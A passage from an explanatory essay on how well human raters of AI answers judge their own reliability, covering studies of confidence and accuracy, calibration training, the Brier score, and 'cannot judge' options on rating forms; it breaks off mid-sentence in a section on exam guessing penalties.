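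If we read the confidence scale as a percentage, accuracy fell by almost 50 points and confidence by 8, so *b* is about 0.16. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports a similar mismatch. On the case participants found easiest, 70% were right and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On another, 35% were right and average confidence was still 6.3, so *b* is about 0.25. In both studies, people were less confident on harder cases, but their confidence fell far too little to show how much harder those cases were.

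Meyer and colleagues also asked the internists what further help they would want, including second opinions and referrals. According to CRICO's summary, the internists did not generally seek more tests or consultations for the difficult cases, though they did ask for more reference material. Doctors who were more confident requested fewer tests, so they seem to have acted on their confidence, which was misplaced. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms for memory, this was a failure of monitoring, not of control. A more convenient way to escalate would not have helped these doctors much, because they did not realise they needed to escalate.

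A study of trainee doctors suggests that people can also find the cases they get wrong harder, yet be little more likely to want help with them. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents in internal medicine rated the cases they got wrong as clearly more complex than the ones they got right, and reported putting more effort into them. But they wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Escalating every case in which they wanted help would have caught few more errors than escalating the same share of cases, 63%, at random. It might be better to ask raters how difficult they found an item than whether they need help with it.

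The same residents' average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in their average accuracy, so a hospital could not have found its better residents by asking who felt confident. Because this figure compares residents with one another, it does not show whether each resident was more accurate on the cases where they felt more confident.

However, *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* cites several studies in which doctors' confidence in a diagnosis did correspond to its accuracy, and notes that emergency doctors tend to order more tests when they are uncertain. In its own results, patients who ended up with a vague diagnosis had not received more tests than patients with a specific one, which fits that pattern less well. Meyer and colleagues also used unusually hard cases, in which only one diagnosis in seventeen was right. With so few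 correct diagnoses, it is hard to tell whether doctors are more confident when they are right, and most ordinary cases are much easier.

### What weather forecasters have that raters lack

A few professions do much better. A 1981 review of calibration research, summarized in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), described weather forecasters as "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically have several years of experience assigning probabilities. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) adds bridge players and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in predicting world events).

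A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. A bridge player commits to winning a certain number of tricks and knows the result within minutes. Both state their expectations in a form that the outcome can contradict, and both learn the outcome quickly. A rater who judges an AI answer about cancer usually does neither. The rating goes into a dataset with thousands of others, and the rater is unlikely to hear if it was wrong. Doctors are somewhere in between, because they get some feedback but may not hear about a misdiagnosis if the patient goes to another doctor.

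Good calibration would not be enough, since Ana's corrected confidence was calibrated but still useless. Forecasters are useful because they can say 5% on some days and 90% on others, based on satellite images and pressure readings. Raters who know nothing about drugs have no comparable evidence. From years of results, they could learn that they judge about half of drug doses correctly, which would be a good reason to give all such items to someone else, but they still could not tell which of their judgments were correct.

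### Judging code, proofs and research

Programmers' confidence was almost useless in a recent experiment on AI-written code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's output is right. About half the assertions were wrong.

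The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly, so their confidence, like Ana's, had almost no sensitivity. Neither programming experience nor knowledge of Python predicted accuracy, so a developer could not have solved the problem by selecting programmers for either.

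The worst case shows how such a mistake can feel like a correct judgement. The function takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without duplicates. The faulty assertion looks like a restatement of this, but if the first list contains the number 1 twice, it wrongly requires 1 to appear twice in the output. Of the people who saw the faulty assertion, 10% spotted the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. A programmer who doesn't think of a list with a repeated number won't find the fault and has no reason to feel unsure.

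Accepting an assertion quickly was a slight warning sign of a missed fault, while the programmers' reported confidence gave no such warning. Programmers who caught a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. When the assertion was correct, right and wrong judgements took about the same time.

Even very strong mathematicians overlook errors without feeling unsure. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded more than 5,000 AI-written proofs of competition problems. All the judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They could decline a proof that was beyond their expertise or too convoluted, and they could mark a grade as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

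A second judge graded about a tenth of the proofs, and the two agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, then

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%. So even if every "uncertain" mark had fallen on a wrong grade, the judges would have flagged at most about three in five of their mistakes. The true share is probably much lower, since they used the mark for borderline proofs, and some of those grades must have been right. When the project's coordinator looked into the disagreements, most came from an error in the proof that one judge had missed. Two judges can also miss the same error, in which case both the error rate and the number of unflagged mistakes are higher than this. These are excellent graders all the same. Their confidence is well calibrated in the sense that they are nearly always sure and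 nearly always right, but it would do little to help anyone find the remaining 5%.

Confidence also seems to be a poor guide to accuracy when people judge research quality. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts' average confidence was 3.58 out of 5 when their ratings were correct and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. For less senior raters, the averages were 3.58 and 3.40. With 2,530 ratings, that difference is almost certainly real, but it is too small to separate correct ratings from wrong ones. The experts' self-reported familiarity with each topic was even less useful. It correlated with being correct at 0.01, compared with 0.06 for confidence. This weakens the case for letting raters choose their own subjects, at least when they are judging quality rather than fact.

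Raters' confidence was more informative in a task that needs no special knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) asked people which of two stories was more like a third, and compared their answers with an AI judge's. Where the AI judge was most confident, it agreed with 97% of the answers people gave with full confidence and about two thirds of those they gave with low confidence. But there were only 69 such comparisons, the AI judge could be wrong, and the pattern reversed on items where the judge was slightly less confident.

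Steady confidence is a problem only when accuracy drops, as it did with the programmers. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of comments, some of which contained a fallacy. The fallacies affected their logic ratings far more than their confidence. This is what one would expect if people spotted the fallacies and were as sure that those comments were wrong as they were that the others were right.

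### How polish raises confidence

Some of these failures probably have a common cause. People can't directly tell whether they are right, so they judge partly by how easily an answer comes to mind or how smoothly it reads. This often works, because people who know a subject can easily follow a correct explanation, and writers who are confused about a subject often explain it confusingly. But AI models write fluently even when they are wrong, so readers can mistake how easy the text is to follow for a sign that it is correct.

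In the experiment with programmers, Kaufman and Murali showed some assertions with an AI-written comment in plain English and varied the comments' quality. An exact comment described everything the assertion checked, while a vague one left something out, such as the requirement that the output contain no duplicates. The programmers were not significantly more accurate with exact comments than with none. With vague comments they were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without comments, but their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

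The rise in confidence was statistically clear, but the fall in accuracy was clear only in comparison with exact comments, so vague comments may be useless rather than harmful. Either way, the programmers felt surer without becoming more accurate. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten other programmers to think aloud, most first read the English description and then checked the code against it. A vague comment is easy to agree with because it contains less that could be wrong, and programmers who agree with it may then accept the code too.

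The length of an explanation appears to have a similar effect. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged how likely an AI model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

References can have the same effect, even on experts. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians resisted 92% of wrong AI recommendations without a supporting citation, but only 35% with one. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, which makes them a better cue than length, but an AI model can supply a citation for wrong advice as well as for correct advice.

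Doctors can tell whether an answer is accurate, and not just well communicated, if they know the right diagnosis and score the two qualities separately. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians first settled the diagnosis for 40 rare cases, and medical experts then scored AI models' answers on seven separate qualities. When the researchers removed the most telling clues from the cases, GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, still scored 0.88 out of 1 for communication but only 0.45 for diagnostic accuracy. These scores show that the style of an answer revealed little about its content, which is a problem for a layperson who doesn't know the diagnosis.

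Evaluators without such an anchor tend to blur the distinctions. In *Plausibility as Failure*, by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), people assessed several AI models' answers over three rounds using separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, but often failed to keep them apart. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. This suggests that the separate boxes Coyne recommends for rating forms will not by themselves stop raters' judgements of tone from affecting their judgements of fact.

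### Which reports of doubt are worth acting on

People are more likely to notice that they have no answer than that they have overlooked a flaw. Someone who can't recall a country's capital knows it at once, and students who could skip questions of that kind used the option well. But the programmers who accepted a faulty assertion and the mathematicians who missed a gap in a proof hadn't seen the flaw, so they had nothing to be unsure about. Confidence is therefore most useful for items that depend on a fact the rater either knows or doesn't, except for deceptive questions such as the one about Australia's capital. It is least useful for long answers in which one wrong step is hidden among many right ones.

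It also makes sense to take raters' doubt more seriously than their certainty. The car-advertisement workers who misjudged their own scores went on to do much worse than the others, and low confidence went with more disagreement in most of the story comparisons. But people were also highly confident in wrong diagnoses and wrong judgements of code, and a fifth of the general-knowledge answers they called certain were wrong. If a nurse says "I can't judge" about a drug dose, the developer has a good reason to escalate the item. The developer learns much less when the nurse expresses no doubt, and almost nothing when a rater with no medical knowledge expresses none.

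The way a developer presents an item could make doubt easier to notice. Raters normally see two finished answers, the arrangement most likely to hide a gap in their knowledge. A developer could instead ask for the safe dose first and show the two responses afterwards. A rater who leaves the dose blank has abstained on the facts before either response could suggest an answer. Koch similarly recommends that people who use AI tools commit to a prediction before seeing the AI's reasoning. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, confidence was a better guide to accuracy when students had to produce an answer than when they picked one from a list. Asking for an answer first would take longer than an ordinary comparison and would suit only questions with short factual answers.

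## Whether training and feedback improve self-assessment

Unlike weather forecasters, raters rarely learn whether they were right, but a developer with a stock of gold items could tell them. This feedback might make raters better calibrated, or more sensitive, so that more of their doubts are about judgements they get wrong. Or it might just make them more hesitant about everything.

The number of escalations doesn't show whether raters have become better at recognizing items they would misjudge or just more hesitant overall. For example, a rater who would get 70 of 100 items right might, before training, escalate ten of them more or less at random.

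| | Items escalated | Errors among them | Accuracy on the items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 3 | 70% |
| After training, if more hesitant about everything | 40 | 12 | 70% |
| After training, if more sensitive | 40 | 22 | 87% |

Either way, the rater escalates 30 more items, which the developer pays specialists to judge. The remaining labels improve only in the last row.

### What a better Brier score can mean

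Researchers often measure the effect of such training with the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Ana, who was 90% sure of all 100 preference pairs and got 70 right, has a Brier score of (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. If feedback taught her to say 70% instead, her score would improve by 16%, to 0.21, but her sensitivity would not change.

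The score splits into parts that show why. If a share $w_k$ of the answers has stated confidence $f_k$, a share $a_k$ of those answers is right, and overall accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k w_k (f_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, which is subtracted, measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, a form of sensitivity. The last term depends only on how many answers are right. Ana's score is 0.04 − 0 + 0.21, or 0.25. Ben, whose confidence separated his better ratings from his worse ones, scores 0.0625 − 0.04 + 0.21, or about 0.23. Feedback that removed all his miscalibration would lower his score to 0.17, but he had the sensitivity that makes him useful, the 0.04, before the feedback. A better Brier score can therefore come from better calibration, better sensitivity or more knowledge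 of the subject.

The best-known success in the field comes from a four-year forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored. Barbara Mellers, Welton Chang and colleagues gave some of the volunteers less than an hour of training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained ones. That is a large gain for less than an hour of training, but it may not reflect better self-assessment, because looking up how often similar events happen improves forecasts by itself. The equivalent lesson for raters would be to ask how often similar AI answers are wrong.

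### The dispute over sensitivity

Because sensitivity depends partly on skill, experiments on it need to hold skill constant. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) recruited 61 people on Mechanical Turk, who saw pairs of images, picked the brighter one and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. To control for skill, the software made the images harder or easier to tell apart as people went along, so that everyone stayed at about 75% correct.

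Participants trained for eight sessions of 270 trials, each on a separate day, and received points after every 27 trials. For 29 people, the points depended on how well their confidence matched their answers, measured as 1 minus the Brier score. For the other 32, they depended on the difficulty level reached in the brightness task. The first group's calibration scores improved, while the second group's got worse. The first group also improved on images they had not trained with and on a memory test unrelated to brightness. If that result holds, a developer could train raters on inexpensive items of any kind and expect the benefit to carry over to medicine.

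Carpenter and colleagues also reported a gain in metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what a person's skill at the task would allow. But the evidence on whether this gain carried over to the memory test was inconclusive. The participants had also become more confident, whereas a developer would want overconfident raters to become less confident.

*Metacognitive Improvement* (Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues, 2022) argues that the gain was not due to training. It points to two changes between the first (baseline) session and the second. Rewards began in the second session, and rewards alone can raise people's confidence. The meaning of the confidence scale also changed. In the first session, people naturally used "very low confidence" for a guess, which has a 50% chance of being right. In the training sessions, the points system treated the same rating as a 0% chance,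 meaning that the person was sure they had picked the wrong image. People are rarely sure of that, so they had good reason to move up the scale.

People could earn more points just by giving higher confidence ratings. The scoring rule counted the four ratings as 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. At 75% accuracy, someone who always answers "low confidence" has a Brier score of 0.36, and someone who always answers "high confidence" has a better score of 0.19, although neither person distinguishes one answer from another.

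Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They simulated people who merely shifted their ratings upwards, and found that the calibration score rose but metacognitive efficiency fell, whereas efficiency had risen in their experiment. Rouy and colleagues reply that the shift may still have helped efficiency, since it is probably easier to use two ratings consistently than four. The timing also favours their explanation. When they reanalysed the original data, they found that the trained group had improved relative to the control group between the first session and the second. Between the second session and the last, when nearly all the training took place, the changes in the two groups did not differ significantly.

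They then repeated the experiment with rewards and a 50% to 100% scale in every session. Metacognitive efficiency did not improve. In their analysis, the data were about six times more likely if training had no effect than if it had one. This is moderate evidence from 18 people, and the researchers reused the control group from the original experiment. They had, however, set their rule for stopping data collection in advance.

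*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports similar results from a much larger project, with 518 people across two experiments. About half of them learned after each answer whether it was right. Even after seven days, feedback had no effect on how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, though it did improve their calibration. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people adjust their strategy, such as how readily they say "sure", but does not improve the underlying judgement.

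All three studies trained people on simple perceptual tasks, so raters might be able to improve in a way those tasks do not allow. Eva, the imaginary rater who prefers whichever answer is more polished, is confident because she trusts a bad cue. If she saw forty medical items in which the polished answer was wrong half the time, she might stop trusting polish and notice that she had no other basis for judging. Deciding which of two pictures is slightly brighter involves no comparable cue to unlearn. This is still a hypothesis, and it does not by itself justify a developer paying for eight sessions of training.

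### Five rounds of prediction and feedback

Calibration is much easier to improve. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, improved it with five practice trials and also tested whether people then made better decisions about getting help. Their participants had to remember where to drag certain numbered circles on a screen. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each correct circle, or use reminders, which made mistakes rare but reduced the reward to between 2 and 9 points. This choice resembles a rater's choice between answering and paying for a specialist. A person who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders should use reminders only when each correct circle would still earn more than 6 points.

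In the first experiment, half of the 164 people predicted before each practice trial how many circles they would get right, and learned the true number afterwards. The other half only practised. When everyone then predicted their performance on the main task, the trained group was off by 16 percentage points on average and the untrained group by 26. The trained group also made better choices about using reminders. Untrained people would accept about 5.1 points to use reminders when they should have held out for 6.7, and training halved that 1.6-point gap.

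Most of these people had underestimated their memory and asked for help too often. The training made them more confident on average, so it clearly did not work by making everyone cautious. A second experiment, with 416 people in four groups, separated the parts of the training:

| Practice | Average error when predicting performance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary practice | 25 |
| Predicting only | 28 |
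| Predicting, then seeing the result | 18 |
| The same, plus a statement of over- or underestimation | 19 |

Asking people how sure they were, without telling them how they did, had no measurable effect in this study. Telling them that they had been overconfident was no more effective than just showing them the figures. The groups that saw their results also made better use of reminders. But these gains appeared only in the size of people's errors. Ngai and Gilbert had originally planned to test whether average confidence and reminder use would shift in a particular direction, and neither did. Their explanation is that overconfident people became less confident and underconfident people became more confident, so the changes cancelled out.

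Better calibration does not always change what people do. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert (2020) gave people nine trials with feedback. According to Ngai and Gilbert, this improved people's predictions but not their choices about reminders. Ngai and Gilbert used a more sensitive measure and paid a bonus to the better-scoring half of participants. Raters who learn that they get half of drug doses wrong may likewise keep answering if they are paid to answer.

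It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Ngai and Gilbert's participants were still better calibrated at the end of the same session. In *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback* (2018), people who received feedback on a memory task had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy in most of the practice sessions, but this advantage was gone at the final test, when the feedback stopped. Both experiments also concern calibration, not sensitivity.

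### Interventions for people who work with AI

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy, using a task somewhat like rating. The 241 participants read short profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The "Think" group had to name features of the profile that favoured the other answer and give the most likely reason they might be wrong. The "Bet" group could stake up to 10 coins on each answer. The "Feedback" group first did 20 extra profiles, saw the right answer after each, and got a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

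All three groups were more accurate than people who received no intervention. "Think" and "Feedback" also improved calibration, but "Bet" did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins may not have been motivating enough, which seems likely, since 10 coins were worth five cents.

The researchers' measure of calibration sorts answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level. It does not measure sensitivity, and it can improve without any change in confidence. If people stay 85% sure but work harder on the profiles and raise their accuracy from 65% to 70%, the gap shrinks by five points. This may explain part of the improvement, since the share of overconfident answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The evidence that people learned something is stronger for "Feedback", because the researchers measured its effect after it had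 ended, whereas the "Think" questions were still on the screen. People also found "Think" more mentally demanding, which is a drawback for raters with 15 minutes per task.

People who received no intervention had the worst-calibrated confidence, but they thought their confidence was more appropriate than people in the "Think" and "Feedback" groups thought theirs was. A developer therefore cannot judge a training course by asking raters whether it helped.

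In another experiment, 117 people made the same predictions with advice from an AI model that stated its confidence. Those who had been through the feedback session did not follow the AI significantly more or less often than those who had not. But when they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to choose the more confident prediction, whether it was their own or the AI's, which is a sensible rule if both are well calibrated.

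Training that concentrates on people's mistakes can overcorrect. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a tutorial meant to show people that they were worse at logic questions than they believed. It had four questions of a kind that people tend to get wrong with high confidence, and it explained why each wrong answer was wrong and why the right one was right. The tutorial reduced overestimation, but it misled some of the people who had underestimated themselves to begin with and needed to hear about their successes.

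People can also change how they use help without getting better at judging their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that would give the full answer if asked. After each item, some people read a short comment on how much of the work they had left to the assistant and what this meant for their own practice. The comments roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer, though the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be close to zero. People who read the comments also did better on a later test without the assistant, but they were no better at predicting their scores, and their confidence was no more reliable a guide to which of their answers were right.

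The comments were about using the assistant, not about confidence, so the study did not test calibration training. With only six test items per person, it also had little chance of detecting a change in sensitivity, and no chance for anyone who got all six right. But the result is a warning to developers that if raters escalate more after a course, it may be because they learned that the company wants more escalations.

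### Practice without an answer key

Raters get plenty of practice, usually without learning whether their judgments were right. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people who labelled techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again.

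The raters were faster the second time, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, with increases in every group. It is harder to say whether they became more accurate, because the dialogues had no answer key. Agreement among the experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while agreement among the non-experts went from 0.290 to 0.286. The non-experts became more certain without agreeing more, which is what one would expect if practice had made them more comfortable with the task but not better at it.

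Markiewicz and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about the experts, whose later descriptions were fuller. They also trained AI models on the early labels and on the late ones. Given 30 labelled dialogues as examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the late ones, while a small Llama model improved by less than 0.01. But the researchers scored the models against labels that the same 25 people had produced between the early and late sets. If the annotators had settled into shared habits during those weeks, the late labels would match these better whether or not the habits were correct.

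### A course for raters

These results favour a short course with scored feedback over a long one. Five to twenty items were enough to improve calibration in the experiments, and 2,160 trials have not been shown to improve sensitivity.

The course would use practice items with known answers, drawn from the subjects the rater will work on. They should include wrong answers in confident prose, but also plenty of items that the rater can judge, since raters who see only traps may learn to distrust everything. For each item, the rater picks a response and gives a percentage from 50 to 100. Percentages avoid the confusion over what "very low confidence" means. The right answer appears immediately afterwards, and the rater's record builds up by subject and by level of confidence. Part of one imaginary rater's record might look like this, with a stated rule to escalate anything below a 70% chance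 of being right:

| Subject | Stated confidence | Right answers | Under the 70% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80% | 22 of 40 (55%) | Escalate |
| Medicine | 95% | 17 of 20 (85%) | Answer |
| Python code | 80% | 32 of 40 (80%) | Answer |

The rater learns that "80% sure" is good enough for code but not for medicine. With 40 items, the numbers are still rough. The true accuracy for the first row is probably between 40% and 69%, and for code it could plausibly be just below the threshold. The developer should keep adding gold items to the record once the real work begins.

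For items where a mistake would be serious, the form could also include the "Think" question about the most likely reason the rater would be wrong. Asking it every time would take too long.

A developer could also track raters' confidence and accuracy without training them. If raters report their confidence on every item, software can check how often a rater has been right when "80% sure" in that subject, and escalate the item if that rate is too low. Training matters more when the form has only a skip button, because the rater then has to apply the threshold alone. Neither approach helps with Ana, whose confidence never varies. Teaching her some pharmacology might help, since He and colleagues note that Kruger and Dunning reduced people's overestimation by training them in the task itself.

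To find out whether the course had worked, the developer would randomly assign some raters to it and test everyone a few weeks later on new gold items, without feedback. The developer would then compare how often raters in each group escalate items they would have got wrong and how often they escalate items they would have got right. If both rates rise together, the course has only made people hesitant. If raters normally use an AI assistant, the test should include it. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and immediate feedback only partly prevented this. To show that the course improves an AI model, the developer would also need to train a separate reward model on each group's labels and compare the two.

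## Whether raters use an option to decline, and who takes the items they pass on

Better self-assessment helps only if the rating form lets raters act on it, and forms differ considerably in what they allow. In the painkiller pair, response A gives the right dose but is clumsily written, while response B confidently gives a wrong dose. The table uses the example of a rater who finds B better written but does not know which dose is right.

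| What the form offers | What this rater enters | What the developer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | B | The rater chose B, for unknown reasons |
| Skip | Nothing | The rater gave no answer, perhaps from ignorance, distaste or boredom |
| Tie | "About equal" | The two responses are equally good (untrue) |
| Both bad | "Both bad" | Neither response is acceptable (untrue) |
| Confidence scale | B, 55% sure | The rater leans towards B, on dose or on prose |
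| Note of inexpertise | B, "I don't know the dose" | The vote says little about the dose |
| "Cannot judge" | "Cannot judge" | The rater lacks the knowledge |
| Separate questions | Prose: B. Dose: "cannot judge" | B reads better, and someone else must check the dose |
| Referral | "Send to a pharmacist" | The item needs a particular kind of specialist |

An honest rater may still pick "about equal" if the form has no option to decline. The developer then has a false judgement that looks considered. In training, a false tie between a right and a wrong dose pulls their scores together, whereas "cannot judge" gives no reason to change either score.

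Some developers leave ties out of training, as Huang and colleagues did with MultiPref, so a tie has the same immediate effect as a "cannot judge" entry. But a tie is a finished judgement, and an item marked "cannot judge" still needs another rater. A pair marked "both bad" has also been judged, for example by a pharmacist who knows that both doses are wrong, and it needs a better answer rather than another rater.

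Existing rating forms cover these cases unevenly. MultiPref's raters could call a tie and record their confidence. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of AI answers, has offered "tie" and "both are bad", but a voter who doesn't know which answer is better has to pick one of those or leave. The mathematicians who graded the Open Proof Corpus could decline a proof or mark a grade as uncertain. Google's contractors can no longer skip specialist prompts, so they write a note instead.

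*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest definitions of when to abstain. Ten physicians marked AI answers as correct, incorrect or "abstain", and the guidelines reserved "abstain" for a physician who lacked the expertise to judge the answer confidently. A vague answer counted as incorrect, so physicians had no reason to abstain merely because an answer was poor.

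### How often people decline

Paid raters given an explicit option to abstain can still use it far less often than they make mistakes. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired workers through the freelance marketplace Upwork to sort news stories into four sections, complaints about financial products into six categories, and film plots into four genres. The instructions told workers to enter 0 if they were unsure. Ten people labelled each news story and complaint, and nine labelled each film plot.

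| Collection (3,000 texts each) | Average accuracy | Abstentions | Texts that everyone got wrong | Texts that everyone got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 74.1% | 3.4% | 89 | 272 |
| Complaints | 78.6% | 7.9% | 36 | 671 |
| Film plots | 56.5% | 3.0% | 16 | 19 |

Abstaining prevented at most about 37% of the workers' potential mistakes on complaints, 13% on news and 7% on films, assuming they would have mislabelled every text they skipped. The film plots were the hardest of the three to label, and workers skipped the fewest of them. Their most common mistake on these was calling a comedy a drama, and a plot summary that reads like a drama gives little sign that the film was a comedy.

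Lost pay does not explain the low rates. Each worker received $120 for completing all 3,000 texts, an estimated 20 to 25 hours of work, and nothing for completing fewer. A 0 counted towards the total like any other entry, and it took less thought. Some workers may still have worried that a file full of zeros would be rejected.

Some of the 89 news stories that everyone got wrong may show the need for a better answer key rather than better self-knowledge among workers. Totakura and colleagues give the example of a story about a survey that found currency traders gloomy about the dollar. Nine workers labelled it "business" and one "sports", but the key listed it as "world". Most editors would probably choose "business" too. A skip button would not help here, because the workers had a sensible answer and no reason to doubt it, and a financial specialist would also have said "business". Totakura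 and colleagues suggest letting people enter a second choice, which would at least record that two categories overlap.

Workers abstained more often on complaints that a statistical classifier was less certain about. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) ranked the complaints by the classifier's uncertainty and found that workers abstained 2.8% of the time on the most certain tenth and 17.3% of the time on the least certain tenth. The differences between workers were even larger. One abstained on about 3% of the complaints and another on about 25%, although everyone saw the same ones.

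Items that are hard for a classifier aren't necessarily hard for a person. In their experiment, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan kept the workers' pattern of abstentions but replaced the labels with correct ones, so their results don't show whether people skipped the complaints they would have got wrong.

The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study followed a similar pattern. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. On the hardest, about a quarter of the physicians abstained more than 41% of the time and another quarter less than 8%. The trend may be partly circular, because the physicians rated the difficulty themselves and people tend to call a question hard when they can't judge the answers. The physicians were also co-authors of the study, so they had less reason than a contractor to worry about how an abstention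 would look. They abstained even though the form showed them a reference answer.

People use the option much more when the item clearly lacks information. In preparing *Know What Not To Know* (2023), Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers phrases that people had used to describe a laptop or jacket they wanted. For the phrase "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", 63% chose "don't know / unsure", and expertise would not have helped them decide. People may find it easier to notice missing information in an item than gaps in their own knowledge.

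### Opinions people don't hold, and opinions they don't bother to give

Survey researchers have debated "don't know" options since at least the 1960s. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on public issues and answer more or less at random when asked. George Bishop and colleagues later asked Americans about repealing a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. If raters behave like this, a form without a "cannot judge" option will record judgements they don't hold.

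The opposing worry is that the option gives people an excuse not to think. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. People chose the option more often when they had less education, when they put little effort into the survey, and when the question came later. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to changes in the question. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that such options may lose real opinions without improving the data, and many survey organisations stopped offering them.

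A more recent experiment partly revives Converse's view. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies. Half saw only "support" and "oppose", though they knew they could skip any question. The other half also saw "don't know". The first group skipped 10 times in 19,240 opportunities. The second skipped or chose "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15% of the time, rising to 38.5% on whether to keep the federal estate tax. One person who had answered "don't know" about that tax was later asked the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid."

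The 10 skips may be the most useful result in this literature for anyone designing a rating form. If the form doesn't list "cannot judge" next to the other answers, a developer may see almost no skips even though its raters are free to skip, so a low number of skips is poor evidence that raters could judge every item.

Forcing an answer changed the results mainly among people who knew little about politics. Without a "don't know" option, these people split almost evenly on the estate tax. When the option was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Well-informed people answered much the same way with or without the option. Averaged over all respondents and all eight questions, the effect on support was about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. On three questions, poorly informed people did not move towards an even split when they had to answer.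 Elkjær and Wlezien suggest these people may have relied on rules of thumb.

The dispute is about questions of opinion, but raters also judge facts, such as a drug dose. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by Luskin and Bullock on factual questions, which found that "don't know" mostly meant that people lacked the knowledge. The case for letting raters decline is therefore stronger in medicine, code and mathematics than in public policy.

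Raters are as likely as survey respondents to get tired or put in little effort. A developer can check for both by mixing in some very easy gold items. If a rater marks "cannot judge" on a question that nearly everyone can answer, or uses that option much more often in the last hour of a shift even though the items are in random order, the cause is probably tiredness or low effort. If the abstentions cluster in one subject and come after a normal amount of reading, it is much more likely that the rater doesn't know enough to judge.

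### Exams that penalise guessing

Exams raise a related problem, because equally knowledgeable people differ in how readily they leave a question blank. A traditional marking scheme for questions with *k* options gives one mark for a right answer, nothing for a blank, and takes away

$$\frac{1}{k-1}$$

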